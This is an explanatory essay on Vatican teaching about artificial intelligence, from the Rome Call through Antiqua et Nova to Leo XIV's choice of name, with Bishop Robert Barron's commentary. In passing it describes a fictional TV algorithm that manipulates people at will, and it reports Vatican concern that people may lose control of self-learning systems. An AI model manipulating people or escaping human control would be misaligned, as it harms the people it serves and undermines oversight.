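# Bishop Robert Barron on Artificial Intelligence and Vatican Teaching, from the Rome Call to Pope Leo XIV

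## Barron and the Church's statements on AI before 2025

The Catholic Church began to set out a position on artificial intelligence in February 2020, when a Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM and two public bodies signed a voluntary pledge, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Pope Francis then addressed the subject in several messages and speeches. Two Vatican departments issued a long doctrinal note, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025, and Francis's successor, Leo XIV, published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI, in May 2026. Bishop Robert Barron, one of the best-known Catholic broadcasters in the United States, has talked about AI through much of the same period, sometimes in response to the Vatican and sometimes prompted by his own interests, such as a television series he liked.

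Barron is bishop of Winona–Rochester, a diocese in southern Minnesota, and the founder of Word on Fire, a media ministry that publishes his videos, podcasts, articles and books, as well as other people's work. He has a master's degree in philosophy from the Catholic University of America and a doctorate in theology from Paris, where he wrote on Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who brought Aristotle into Christian thought. Most of his audience lives outside his diocese and knows him through media. Word on Fire's first conference on faith and science, held near Dallas in January 2023, drew about 1,000 clergy, members of religious orders and lay people, according to Our Sunday Visitor's *First-ever Wonder Conference boldly goes to frontier of ‘science and religion’*. The organisers expected roughly 750 people at the second, in Rochester, and put AI on the programme, as Dougherty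 reported in *Word on Fire’s Wonder Conference dives into AI, gender and evolution*. The ministry produced that programme, so it isn't evidence of Barron's own views on AI.

### How much weight each text carries

Catholics do not owe all of these texts the same assent, and an encyclical ranks highest among them. Popes almost never use one to define a dogma infallibly, but the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops held from 1962 to 1965, taught that Catholics owe even a pope's non-infallible teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will. The Council also gave a rough test of how much weight a pope intends a statement to carry, based on the kind of document, how often he repeats the point, and how he words it. By that test, a message for an annual observance or a speech to politicians carries less weight than an encyclical, though repeating a demand adds to its weight.

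A note from a dicastery (a department of the Vatican's central administration) ranks below a document that the pope issues in his own name. But a note that the doctrinal department writes and the pope expressly approves, such as *Antiqua et Nova*, shares in his ordinary teaching authority.

As a bishop, Barron also has teaching authority, and Catholics in his diocese of Winona–Rochester owe his teaching on faith and morals a deference that Catholics in other dioceses do not. He does not exercise that authority when he reviews a television show, and his videos and essays on AI are best treated as commentary, which can explain a papal text but cannot add to it or overrule it.

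The Rome Call is not Church teaching. The Vatican academy behind it wanted companies, governments and other religions to sign it, so the text had to make sense to people who accept none of the Church's doctrine.

Whatever a document's rank, Catholics have much more room to disagree with a pope's practical judgements about means than with the principles he states. The claim that human dignity limits what people may hand over to a machine is a principle, while a call for governments to sign a treaty is a practical judgement.

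### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics and related questions, launched the Rome Call in Rome on 28 February 2020. Its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, signed for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Paola Pisano for the Italian government. Pope Francis did not sign. Paglia read out a speech the pope had prepared, according to that day's press release, which the organisers later reposted as *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022).

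The signatories committed to seeking AI that serves every person and does not have profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its sole goal. The Rome Call organisers' summary page, *The call*, groups the commitments under ethics, education and rights, and lists six principles. The wording of those principles has varied, and both versions below condense a longer document.

| Principle | Press release of 2020 | Summary on the website |
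|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Systems must be explainable "in principle" | Systems must be understandable to all |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility, or accountability | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | No creating bias or acting on it | No following or creating biases |
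| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy |

The largest difference is on responsibility. Telling designers to be responsible is close to empty, but requiring that some person answer for whatever a machine does is a real constraint, because no one can then blame the algorithm.

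The list of signatories has grown. Universities joined through a summit at Notre Dame, where eight were due to sign, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Rome Call for AI Ethics*. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed beside Paglia at the Vatican in January 2023 (Catholic Review, *Artificial intelligence must not hurt the most vulnerable, pope says*). The network company Cisco joined on 24 April 2024 (Holy See Press Office, *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2024), and the chipmaker Qualcomm followed on 13 June 2025 (De Persis, *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). Salesforce, which sells business software, signed in October 2025. Some small organizations have also joined, including a girls' school in Dallas.

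The biggest religious signing of the Rome Call took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports that eleven world religions took part and that there were sixteen new signatories, with Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders among those present. It argues that the Call now represents most people on the planet, since 85 percent of humanity identifies with some religious tradition. That does not follow, because a religious leader's signature is weak evidence of what followers think about algorithms, and most followers have probably never heard of the document.

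Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed the Rome Call, though all three had put AI at the centre of their business plans. When Salesforce joined five years later, the organisers' announcement, Rome Call (2025), listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as examples of technology companies that had already joined, but did not mention Facebook, Google or Amazon.

Under the terms in the Rome Call's *Join Us*, an organisation that signs must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them to partners, report what it has done and give the Call visibility. In return it gets a place in a network and a mention on the website. The terms include no audit and no penalty. A company that signs and then sells a biased system has broken its word, but the Call gives nobody the power to act against it. At the launch, Fortune predicted that critics would complain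 about this lack of enforcement and call the principles vague.

Paglia in effect answered that signing was a starting point. He told the first signatories that joining would affect a company's costs and how it develops and distributes its products. That may be true of some of them, but outsiders cannot check this from the public terms. The Call's section on rights does look forward to regulation that protects the weak. Making that regulation is a job for governments, and Francis turned to them next.

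### Francis's messages and the G7 address

Popes publish a message every year for the World Day of Peace on 1 January. Francis (2023) devoted the entire 2024 message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, to AI. He had praised the Rome Call, but here he wrote that it is not enough to presume that the designers of algorithms will act ethically, and that societies also need bodies to examine the ethical questions and protect the people AI affects.

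Part of his reason was his view of AI as "forms of intelligence," a plural he preferred because each system imitates or reproduces only certain functions of the human mind. He saw an "unbridgeable gap" between any such system and a person. He also denied that the technology is neutral, since a system's effects depend as much on what its owners want from it and where they use it as on its design. His examples were programs that rate mortgage applicants, pick job candidates, predict whether convicts will reoffend, or help to settle asylum claims. An error in such a program can affect many people, because the same program handles thousands of cases. He also saw a risk that a few people would collect the gains from automating work while many grew poorer.

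At the end of the message, Francis urged "the global community of nations" to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. States can regulate AI inside their own borders, he argued, but the technology is global. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a voice in the debate. He did not say who would enforce the treaty or which uses it should forbid.

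The message takes a more cautious position on weapons than Francis took six months later. He wrote that remote control had already made soldiers and commanders more detached from the devastation they cause, and that an autonomous weapon can never be a morally responsible subject. He therefore demanded "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight", but did not yet ask for a ban.

A shorter message, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* (Francis, 2024), followed on 24 January 2024 for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. In it, Francis repeated the appeal for a treaty and added that regulation alone would not be enough. People also need what he called wisdom of the heart, the ability to see how the parts of a life fit together and how decisions lead to consequences. He wrote that machines store and correlate far more data than people can, but that only people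 make sense of it. He thought "machine learning" was a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". He warned about deepfakes, which had targeted him, and about news organisations that let software replace reporters on the ground. He also told readers to put aside catastrophic predictions, which he said numb people. Much of the rest of the message consists of open questions, including how to make the owners of digital platforms answer for their content as newspaper editors do, and how to sustain a technology that uses so much energy.

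Francis made the fullest argument on 14 June 2024, when he spoke to the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, at their summit in southern Italy. *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), reported that he asked for shared ethical principles and an outright ban on certain applications. The Vatican published his full prepared text.

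Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, described AI as an unusual kind of tool. A person controls what a knife does, but an AI system can adapt to its task and, if designed to do so, choose how to reach a goal without the person who set it. Francis therefore accepted that machines make choices, in the sense of picking one possibility out of several by fixed criteria or statistical inference. A decision, as he used the word, also requires a practical evaluation of what ought to be done, which he connected to the Greek philosophers' term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Only human beings decide in this sense. He concluded that people must always make the decisions and keep proper control over the choices that machines make.

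Francis gave the example of software that helps a judge decide whether to grant a prisoner home confinement. The program predicts the risk of a new offence from categories of data, which can include ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years ago may affect the prediction. The judge still formally makes the decision, but the program may in practice determine the outcome. Francis also said that people change in ways a machine cannot take into account.

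Francis's argument does not depend entirely on accuracy. If he is right that a decision is an act for which somebody must answer, then even a better prediction is only material for the decision. Judges also sort people into types, and a carefully tested program might make fewer mistakes than a tired judge, but Francis gave no figures that would settle this. The address is weaker where he told the leaders that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds. That description no longer fits AI systems, though his distinction between choosing and deciding does not depend on it.

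Francis pressed the distinction hardest when discussing weapons. He asked governments to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use", with more human control as the first step. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he wrote. Since he allowed that machines can choose, he was ruling out something they are able to do. In the same address he welcomed the Rome Call as a set of principles on which different cultures, religions and companies can agree, and told the politicians present that it was up to them to create the conditions for using AI well.

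Less than a month later, Francis (2024) quoted the passage on weapons to the religious leaders in Hiroshima, adding a demand that is not in any of the Rome Call's six principles. His successor, Leo XIV (2026), took up the demand on 30 October 2026 in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. He recalled the G7 address, called its words more timely than ever, and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban. By the Council's test of repetition, the demand about weapons now carries much more weight than one speech could have given it.

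### Barron's comments before 2025

A search for comments by Barron on the Rome Call found none. No comments by him on Francis's two messages or the G7 address turned up either, but no query paired his name with those texts. He may well have discussed them in a homily or a podcast. The lack of results is not evidence that he agreed or disagreed with any of these statements.

In 2023 Barron discussed *Mrs. Davis*, a comedy-drama on the streaming service Peacock in which a nun, Sister Simone, takes on an algorithm that knows practically everything, can manipulate people at will, and is usually very helpful. In a 23 May video, *My Current Favorite Show*, Barron (2023) recommended the series and treated idolatry as its central theme. He made the same case at greater length in an essay for Word on Fire, which The Boston Pilot also ran. He warned readers against the show's theology, which he found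 weird, but thought the show captured something true about the human tendency to make idols.

The closest parallel to Barron's warning in Francis's texts is a line in the World Communications Day message about the old temptation "to become like God without God". Barron could not have drawn the parallel, since he spoke eight months before the message appeared. The warnings also differ slightly, because Barron's is about people who turn a machine into a god, while Francis had in mind people who use machines to play God.

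Barron discussed the series again that July on his podcast with his colleague Brandon Vogt. Word on Fire's episode notes list free will and union with Christ among the topics. They also include a listener's question about whether AI is a threat to evangelization or an opportunity for it, but not Barron's answer.

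## Antiqua et Nova and Barron on human and machine intelligence

The Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova* ("old and new"), its account of how a clever machine differs from a mind, a year and a half after Barron's podcast on *Mrs. Davis*. Francis approved the 117-paragraph document on 14 January 2025. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the dicastery for doctrine, and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the one for culture and education, released it on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. The date fits because much of the document's account of the mind comes from Aquinas, as does much of Barron's.

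### The argument step by step

*Antiqua et Nova* begins with how computer scientists use the word "intelligence". Paragraph 7 cites John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a research programme. He described the problem as getting a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. That definition concerns only behaviour. *Antiqua et Nova* identifies the same approach in the Turing test (paragraph 11), which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. It concludes that in AI, a system counts as intelligent if it responds appropriately to a task, however it arrives at the response.

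*Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person (paragraph 10). Most of paragraphs 13 to 29 explain what that means, starting with an old distinction between two ways the same mind works. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio* is reasoning step by step towards a judgement (paragraph 14). Seeing at once that a whole is larger than any of its parts is an example of *intellectus*, and working through a long proof is an example of *ratio*. Reasoning depends on the direct grasp, because the reader of a proof must already see that its starting point is true and then see that each step follows.

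In a footnote to paragraph 12, *Antiqua et Nova* allows machines only "calculative thinking" and computational logic. It never says that computers have *ratio* and lack *intellectus*. That claim would fit badly with Aquinas, for whom these are two modes of a single intelligence and not separate faculties, so a machine could hardly have one without the other.

Antiqua et Nova also describes the human mind as embodied. Spirit and matter form a single nature in a person, so the soul is not a separate part housed in a body (paragraph 16). The intellect's power to reach beyond the material world belongs to the soul, but the soul needs a body to know things in its normal way (paragraph 17). People learn with and through one another (paragraph 18). They also seek the truth, including truths that have no practical use and that the senses cannot reach, and this search finds its highest expression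 in openness to God (paragraphs 21 to 23). Paragraph 27 gives more everyday examples of human intelligence, such as an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss, or a friend who knows the right word to say.

Anyone who uses "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines assumes, often without noticing, that the mind is a set of functions a machine could copy. In a footnote to paragraph 10, *Antiqua et Nova* calls this view functionalist, meaning that it reduces the mind to its functions and assumes that physics or mathematics can capture them completely. The document adds that even if a future artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do any task within human intelligence, appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". Paragraph 35 concludes that people should see AI as a product of human intelligence, not as an artificial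 form of it.

The contrast between "product" and "form" holds only if the cardinals are right, against functionalism, that performing the functions of a mind is not the same as having one. Being a product does not by itself rule out intelligence, and in Catholic belief human beings are themselves the work of another mind.

*Antiqua et Nova* also uses "functionalist" in a second sense. Paragraph 34 warns that treating human and machine intelligence as close equivalents risks a "functionalist perspective" in which society values people for the work they can do. That is a moral attitude, whereas the footnote describes a theory of mind. A philosopher could hold the theory and still believe that an unemployed or bedridden person has the same worth as anyone else. The document claims only that the theory may encourage the attitude, which seems plausible, but it offers no evidence.

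### Responsibility, existential risk and idolatry

Antiqua et Nova holds that only a human being is a moral agent (paragraph 39), so a person should answer for what an AI system does. This is difficult with deep neural networks because people often cannot tell how they reached a result. The document therefore asks for accountability at each stage of a decision, with ultimate responsibility resting on the people who make it (paragraph 44). Users who act on a system's output share that responsibility, and the law should hold companies and other legal entities accountable too (paragraph 46). The document also quotes Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding. A reader can agree with most of this without holding any belief about the soul, because a court can fine a company or jail its director but cannot punish a program.

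Antiqua et Nova discusses existential risk in its section on warfare. Some AI researchers fear that the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and the cardinals write that this danger "demands serious attention" (paragraph 101). The tone has changed from a year earlier, when Francis told readers to put aside catastrophic predictions. But in paragraph 102 the cardinals call the misuse of AI by malicious people the more immediate concern. Oddly, they do not connect existential risk with their warning in paragraph 45 that people may become less able to control systems that learn independently, though many of the worried researchers fear such a loss of control.

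*Antiqua et Nova* says that some people turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment as society loses touch with God (paragraph 104). It suggests that AI may seduce people more easily than older idols did, because the idols of the Psalms had mouths but could not speak, while AI at least appears to speak (paragraph 105). It adds that people who worship a machine are worshipping humanity, since human minds made it and human writing trained it, and that they end up enslaved to their own work.

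### What Barron has said about minds and machines

A search for Barron's name with the note's title and several broader searches for his remarks on AI found no comment by him on the note, though he may have made one. He has talked a good deal about minds and souls, but most of those remarks predate the note and none mentions it, so the comparisons below are not his.

Barron's longest discussion is in *Bishop Robert Barron*, episode 304 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded around May 2022. Fridman works on robotics and AI, and they covered God, evil, mathematics and death, but Barron says nothing about AI or machines in the transcript. When Fridman said that science may not be able to capture consciousness, Barron asked him where the laws of nature come from.

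*Antiqua et Nova* starts from the point that AI researchers define intelligence by tasks, and there is nothing from Barron to compare with this. He usually criticizes scientism, which he defined for Fridman as reducing all knowledge to its scientific form. In a keynote at Word on Fire's first Wonder Conference on 14 January 2023, he said that scientism cannot address beauty, morality or transcendence, according to The Catholic Register's *Boldly going to frontier of science and religion*. Scientism and functionalism often go together, but scientism is a view about what counts as knowledge and functionalism is a view about what a mind is, so someone could reject the first and accept the second.

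Barron comes closer to Antiqua et Nova on the intellect. He told Fridman that mathematics is "an experience of the immaterial". He argued that a pure number or equation would hold in any possible world and has no tie to space or time, so a person who understands one has already stepped outside the purely physical. In the podcast he used this to argue that physical things are not all there is. By the 2023 keynote he was arguing that the mind itself is immaterial, which Word on Fire's summary of the talk lists as one of three ways out of scientism. This agrees with paragraph 17 of Antiqua et Nova, but Barron gives an argument, while the document mostly cites Aquinas and the Second Vatican Council.

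The argument needs a further step, from immaterial numbers to an immaterial thinker. The logician Selmer Bringsjord, who was on the programme for Word on Fire's 2024 conference, addresses this step in a book chapter, "Mathematical Objects are Non-Physical, so we are too", which he discussed in Mind Matters' *From Math to Mind*. Barron did not mention Bringsjord to Fridman and may or may not take the step the same way.

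Barron and *Antiqua et Nova* agree most plainly about the body. Summarizing his 2024 keynote in *Re-naturalizing the Body*, Barron (2025) wrote that the soul is "intimately tied to the body" and present in every detail of it, a view he traced to Aristotle and Aquinas. *Antiqua et Nova* teaches the same in paragraph 16, also drawing on Aquinas.

Barron gave Fridman a fuller and stranger account when they discussed death. Borrowing from John Polkinghorne, a Cambridge physicist who became an Anglican priest, he described what survives death as a pattern. He said this pattern has organised his body since he was a boy in Michigan, although its matter has changed completely. When he dies, he said, God will still know the pattern and can embody it again in some higher kind of matter.

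If a person is a pattern that can pass from one set of matter to another, as Barron's account suggests, a believer in mind uploading could argue that silicon can carry it too. Barron would presumably answer that he meant the pattern of a living human body, and he told Fridman that Christians do not hope for the soul's escape from matter. Antiqua et Nova likewise criticizes transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human nature, for treating the body as an obstacle, in a footnote to paragraph 9. Still, the word "pattern" lends functionalism more support than anything in the note does.

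*Antiqua et Nova* and Barron both describe a human desire that leads toward God, but they locate it in different faculties. *Antiqua et Nova* describes an intellect that seeks truth and keeps wanting to know more until it looks beyond the created world. Barron spoke about the will. He argued that a person seeks one good for the sake of a higher one, like a doll inside a larger doll, and that the series has to end in a supreme good, which is God. He used the interview as an example, saying that he had ultimately come out of a wish for friendship with God.

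Barron's remarks on equality closely match paragraph 34 of *Antiqua et Nova*. He said that people are unequal in beauty, strength, moral attainment and intelligence, but equal because God created them all. *Antiqua et Nova* likewise grounds human worth in the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his image, rather than in skill or achievement. Barron was discussing the American Declaration of Independence, but his reasoning also applies to machines. If greater intelligence does not give one person more dignity than another, it is hard to see how it could give a machine any.

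Barron's commentary on the series *Mrs. Davis* is the only case before 2025 in which he clearly had a machine in mind. The notes to episode 393 of his Word on Fire podcast, *Mrs. Davis, Algorithms, and God*, are written in the first person as Barron's own words, so the interest in AI they express is his and not only his ministry's. Paragraph 105 of *Antiqua et Nova*, published about twenty months after his video on the series, is closer to his warning about idolatry than anything in Francis's earlier messages, since the cardinals also worry about people treating a machine as a god.

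Since *Antiqua et Nova* appeared, Barron has sometimes talked about AI issues unrelated to whether a machine can think. Catholic News Agency's *Artificial Intelligence* page reported that in August 2025 he warned about AI-generated videos that impersonated him. *Antiqua et Nova* condemns this kind of deception in paragraph 87.

### Word on Fire's article on the note

On 20 May 2025, Barron's ministry, Word on Fire, published *Pope Leo XIV and the New Social Question of AI*, an article that discusses the note. Steven Umbrello wrote it, not Barron, though this is easy to miss. In AI and Faith's *A Pope For The Age Of AI*, for instance, Aaron Spitler credits the article to Word on Fire in the text and names Umbrello only in a reference.

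Umbrello presents the note as groundwork for the new pope and reviews its teaching on schools, medicine, labour and war. He particularly stresses subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well, and concludes from paragraph 42 that families, parishes and local schools should help shape how people use AI. He also thought Leo might write an encyclical on AI, which Leo did a year later.

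Umbrello states the central argument of *Antiqua et Nova* more bluntly than the document does, writing that AI "lacks a soul, free will, and moral agency". *Antiqua et Nova* denies that machines are moral agents and attributes the intellect's transcendence and the will's freedom to the human soul, but it never says that AI lacks a soul. That is a fair inference from the text, but it is Umbrello's, and quoting it as the Vatican's wording or Barron's would misattribute it.

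An earlier Word on Fire column in the Madison Catholic Herald shows why the ministry cares whether the human mind differs from a machine. The column draws on Brandon Vogt's discussion of a book by the physicist Stephen Barr, and its premise is that if only matter exists, the human mind must be a machine. It follows that if the mind is more than a machine, materialism is false.

### What a functionalist would answer

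A functionalist would reject the inference from *Antiqua et Nova*'s account of human intelligence to its conclusion about AI. Functionalists define a mental state, such as a belief or a pain, by what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Brains can fill that role, and perhaps other things could too. *Antiqua et Nova* bases its claim that the intellect belongs to the soul on Scripture, Aquinas and earlier Church teaching rather than on premises that an unbeliever shares, so the claim will not persuade a functionalist. The footnote about an artificial general intelligence that remains "functional in nature" will not persuade one either, because functionalists think human minds are functional too.

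The functionalist could add that the Turing test is too easy to criticise, because it measures only outward behaviour, while most functionalists also care about how a system works inside. They can therefore agree with the cardinals that a machine might pass by a trick. They can also accept most of what the note teaches about bodies and relationships. If human thinking depends on having a body, feelings and other people, then a thinking machine may need something that plays the same roles, which would make it harder to build but not impossible.

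Another part of Antiqua et Nova could become outdated as machines improve, because it describes AI as it is now. Paragraphs 30 to 33 compare human intelligence with "current AI systems" and say that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" or form authentic relationships. Paragraph 31 also describes AI as lacking a physical body, though paragraph 96 says that AI runs on physical machines, cables and energy. Paragraph 31 must mean a living body that feels and grows up. A robot with cameras and touch sensors lacks such a body, but it has some of the "sensory input" that the note includes among the things that shape a human mind.

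Bringsjord made riskier claims in Word on Fire's interview *Selmer Bringsjord on Life and Logic* (2024). He called the human mind "stunningly more powerful" than computing machines, partly because it has a body. He also argued that chatbots should never handle subjects such as baptism, because Christian doctrines consist of propositions and a system that learns only from numbers cannot work with propositions. That argument looks weaker now, because language models still learn numerically but can chain propositions together at length, often correctly.

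Barron's argument from mathematics has a similar weakness because it also starts from something people can do. If understanding an equation requires an immaterial mind, then a machine that solves equations and writes proofs either has such a mind or does not understand what it is doing. Barron would surely choose the second. He could say that the machine goes through the steps without seeing that any of them is true, which is roughly what lacking *intellectus* would mean. But nobody can observe that kind of seeing from outside, in a machine or in another person, so he would need a further reason to attribute it to all human beings and to no computer.

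The cardinals could give a better reply, that their case rests on what a person is rather than on a list of tasks. Paragraph 34 extends full dignity to an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering, whatever their abilities. If a patient in a coma keeps that dignity while failing every test of intelligence, then passing every test would not give it to a machine. On this reading, the hedged comparisons in paragraphs 30 to 33 are illustrations, and the argument would still hold if all of them became outdated. Speakers made similar points on a Catholic University of America panel about Leo's encyclical. Yost, a genetics researcher, doubted that intellectual ability was the right measure of a human being, and Camosy said that people are creatures "made to love and be loved" before they are thinking things.

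The coma case, if one accepts it, shows that a human being can be a person without exercising any abilities, but not that abilities could never be enough to make something else a person. To rule that out, the cardinals need the claim that a person is a union of body and spiritual soul and that nothing people build could be one. Catholics have reasons to believe this, from revelation and from Aquinas's philosophy, but *Antiqua et Nova* assumes it more than it proves it.

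The reply also leaves open whether a machine could have experiences. *Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 61 that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy, because emotions involve the whole person, above all the body. That may be right, but the document has no test for it. The Catholic apologist Jimmy Akin conceded the general difficulty in *Data Is a Toaster* (2023), writing that nobody can define consciousness well. Until somebody can, neither the Vatican nor a functionalist can demonstrate whether a machine is conscious.

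## Pope Leo XIV's choice of name and how Barron explained it

Cardinal Robert Prevost, a native of Chicago, became pope on 8 May 2025 and took the name Leo XIV. Two days later, he told the cardinals that he had "different reasons" for the name, but had chosen it mainly because Leo XIII had addressed "the social question" during the first great industrial revolution (Leo XIV, 2025, *Christ our Hope*). This was the nineteenth-century term for the poverty and class conflict that came with the factories. Leo XIV said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI, which pose new challenges for the defence of "human dignity, justice and labour".

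This is the only sentence about AI in the published speech. Leo did not list his other reasons or say what Catholic teaching requires of people who build or use AI. He may have said more in the closed-door discussion that followed, which the Vatican did not publish, according to the USCCB's *Pope Leo* (2025). A video on the same page is titled "A.I. inspired name choice", which goes slightly further than the speech. Leo's main reason for the name was what Leo XIII had done in 1891, and AI was part of why he thought it mattered again.

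Many observers had guessed that the name referred to Leo XIII, but the direct link to AI surprised them, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV and the Challenge of AI* (2025). The pope mentioned AI again a few days later, when he met the journalists who had covered his election.

Just before explaining his name, Leo asked the cardinals to recommit themselves to the path the Church has followed since the Second Vatican Council, as Francis had described it in a 2013 document. He highlighted several of its points, including care for "the least and the rejected" and a trusting dialogue with the contemporary world. He said he chose his name because he felt called to continue on this path.

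### What Rerum Novarum argued

*Rerum Novarum* ("of new things") is the encyclical on capital and labour that Leo XIII issued on 15 May 1891. Catholics usually date their Church's modern social teaching from it. He began with the misery of most working people. He wrote that the old guilds had disappeared in the previous century without being replaced, so each worker faced his employer alone. A few very rich men controlled hiring and trade, and had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself".

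The socialists proposed to end private property, and Leo XIII argued at length that this would hurt the workers first. A labourer who lives cheaply, saves, and buys a field has turned his wages into land, so whoever takes the field takes his wages. He also argued that animals only need to use what is in front of them, while people can foresee that they will be hungry again next year and so need things they can keep. A man who clears and tills a field changes it so thoroughly that nobody can separate his work from the soil. Leo XIII added that because families existed before states, a father's right to provide for his children does not depend on the government's permission.

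Leo XIII argued that private property is compatible with God's gift of the earth to everybody, because God had not assigned any part of it to anyone in particular and had left people to settle the boundaries, and because divided land still feeds those who own none of it. But he distinguished the right to own something from the right to use it however one likes. Following Aquinas, he taught that owners should be ready to share when others are in need. Once a family has met its needs and has enough to live decently in its station, it has a duty to give to the poor from what is left. He called this a duty of charity, not justice, "save in extreme cases", and said human law does not enforce it.

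The idea behind this is that God meant the earth's goods for everyone, which limits what owners may do with their property. Later Catholic teaching calls this idea the universal destination of goods.

Leo XIII did not think workers and employers were natural enemies. He held that workers had to do the work they had agreed to and avoid violence, while employers had to pay justly, not overwork people, and not treat them "as though they were things in the pursuit of gain". He supported the right to form unions and rejected both socialism and unrestricted capitalism. He wanted the state to act when a class of people was suffering harm that nothing else could prevent, but to go no further than the remedy required. He thought the poor had a special claim on its protection because the rich have other ways to protect themselves.

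Much of this applies readily to AI, especially the worry about a few people controlling everyone else's work. Leo XIII's argument from what workers contribute applies less well. He wrote that capital cannot do without labour and that states grow rich only through the labour of working people, and he concluded that workers should share in the benefits they create. A union's power also depends on employers needing its members, since a strike doesn't work otherwise. If an AI system can do the job, the employer may not need them, and the argument gets weaker. The case for protecting workers would then have to rest more on their dignity and on everyone's claim to the earth's goods. Leo XIV did not discuss this difference on 10 May.

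### Barron's explanations in May 2025

Barron was in Rome for the election and discussed the name with Fox News Digital. Fox News' *Bishop explains meaning behind new pope's 'very intriguing' papal name* places him at the Vatican "this week", so it is unclear whether he spoke before or after the pope explained the name that Saturday. He thought the new pope had avoided an easy label. Francis II would have put him in Francis's line, John Paul III would have sounded conservative, and John XXIV would have sounded like a liberal revolutionary. Barron said that by going back more than a century to Leo XIII, the pope was announcing that he would engage critically with the modern world, neither rejecting it nor simply giving in to it.

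Barron illustrated his point with *Rerum Novarum*, which said "no" to Marxism and socialism and "yes" to private property, unions and the universal destination of goods. He concluded that Catholic social teaching does not fit the American categories of left and right. He did not mention AI in the quoted remarks.

Barron (2025) developed the same reading in *What Leo's choice of name tells us about the new pope*, an essay for Fox News on 14 May, four days after the pope's speech. He admitted that he had confidently told reporters no American would be elected. He wrote that the Church had at first reacted to modern revolutions and Marxism with a one-sided "no", which Leo XIII replaced with a subtler response. By taking his name, the new pope was indicating "that he will say both yes and no to the modern world". Barron then turned to matters he considered deeper than politics, noting that Leo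 belongs to the Augustinian order and that his first words from the balcony were about the peace of the risen Christ. Barron sees evangelism as a pope's first role, ahead of administration.

The essay mentions neither AI nor the speech of 10 May, and Barron gave no reason for leaving them out. The pope's explanation was public, and Fox News itself covered it in *Pope Leo XIV, in first address to cardinals, claims AI poses 'new challenges for the defense of human dignity'*.

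Barron's reading is compatible with the pope's, and the speech gives it some support, since Leo listed dialogue with the contemporary world among his points just before he explained his name. Their explanations differ more over Francis. Barron stressed that the pope had passed over the name Francis II, and he saw the traditional vestments on the balcony as a gesture to conservatives who had felt marginalised under Francis. Leo presented the name as a way of continuing on a path that Francis had "masterfully" described. A pope could intend both, but Barron's essay does not convey this continuity with Francis.

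Like Barron, the National Catholic Register editorial describes Leo XIII as a pope who rejected two extremes and did not condemn industrialisation as such. It predicts that the new Leo will treat AI the same way, by trying to humanise it. Barron's "yes and no" would fit AI well, but he did not apply it to AI in May.

Barron's quotation from *Rerum Novarum* makes a stronger claim than the Vatican's English text. In the essay, he quoted a "breathtaking line" saying that once necessity and propriety have had their due, the rest of what one owns "belongs to the poor". He attributed nearly the same words to Leo XIII in the interview. The Vatican's English text describes a duty to give to the poor out of what remains, normally as a matter of charity. If my surplus already belongs to you, I am keeping your property when I hold on to it, and you might reasonably ask a court to get it back. Under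 a duty of charity, the surplus is still mine, though I may be a bad Christian for keeping it. The difference matters for anyone who wants to know what the owners of a very profitable AI company owe other people.

Barron also told Fox News that Leo XIII was a great defender of "the market economy". That is fair on property and wages, but Leo XIII complained of "the greed of unchecked competition" in the third paragraph of *Rerum Novarum*.

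Three days after the essay, Barron gave the commencement address at the Catholic University of America, his old university. Barron (2025), in *Bishop Robert Barron Shares “the Pearl of Great Price”*, told the graduates that the pope had taken his name in tribute to Leo XIII, "who presided over the establishment of this great institution". He spent one sentence on the name and did not mention *Rerum Novarum* or AI. Most of the speech was about the desire for God, and he advised the graduates to find a way to make their lives a gift to others.

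### The podcast on the name and AI

Barron's podcast discussed AI together with the pope's choice of name in its 500th episode on 28 July 2025, eleven weeks after the pope's speech. Word on Fire (2025) introduces the episode by asking whether the social thought of Leo XIII's time can still help in a world of AI, robots, transhumanism, and less physical contact between people. The introduction is unsigned, and the episode notes list timestamped topics but not Barron's answers.

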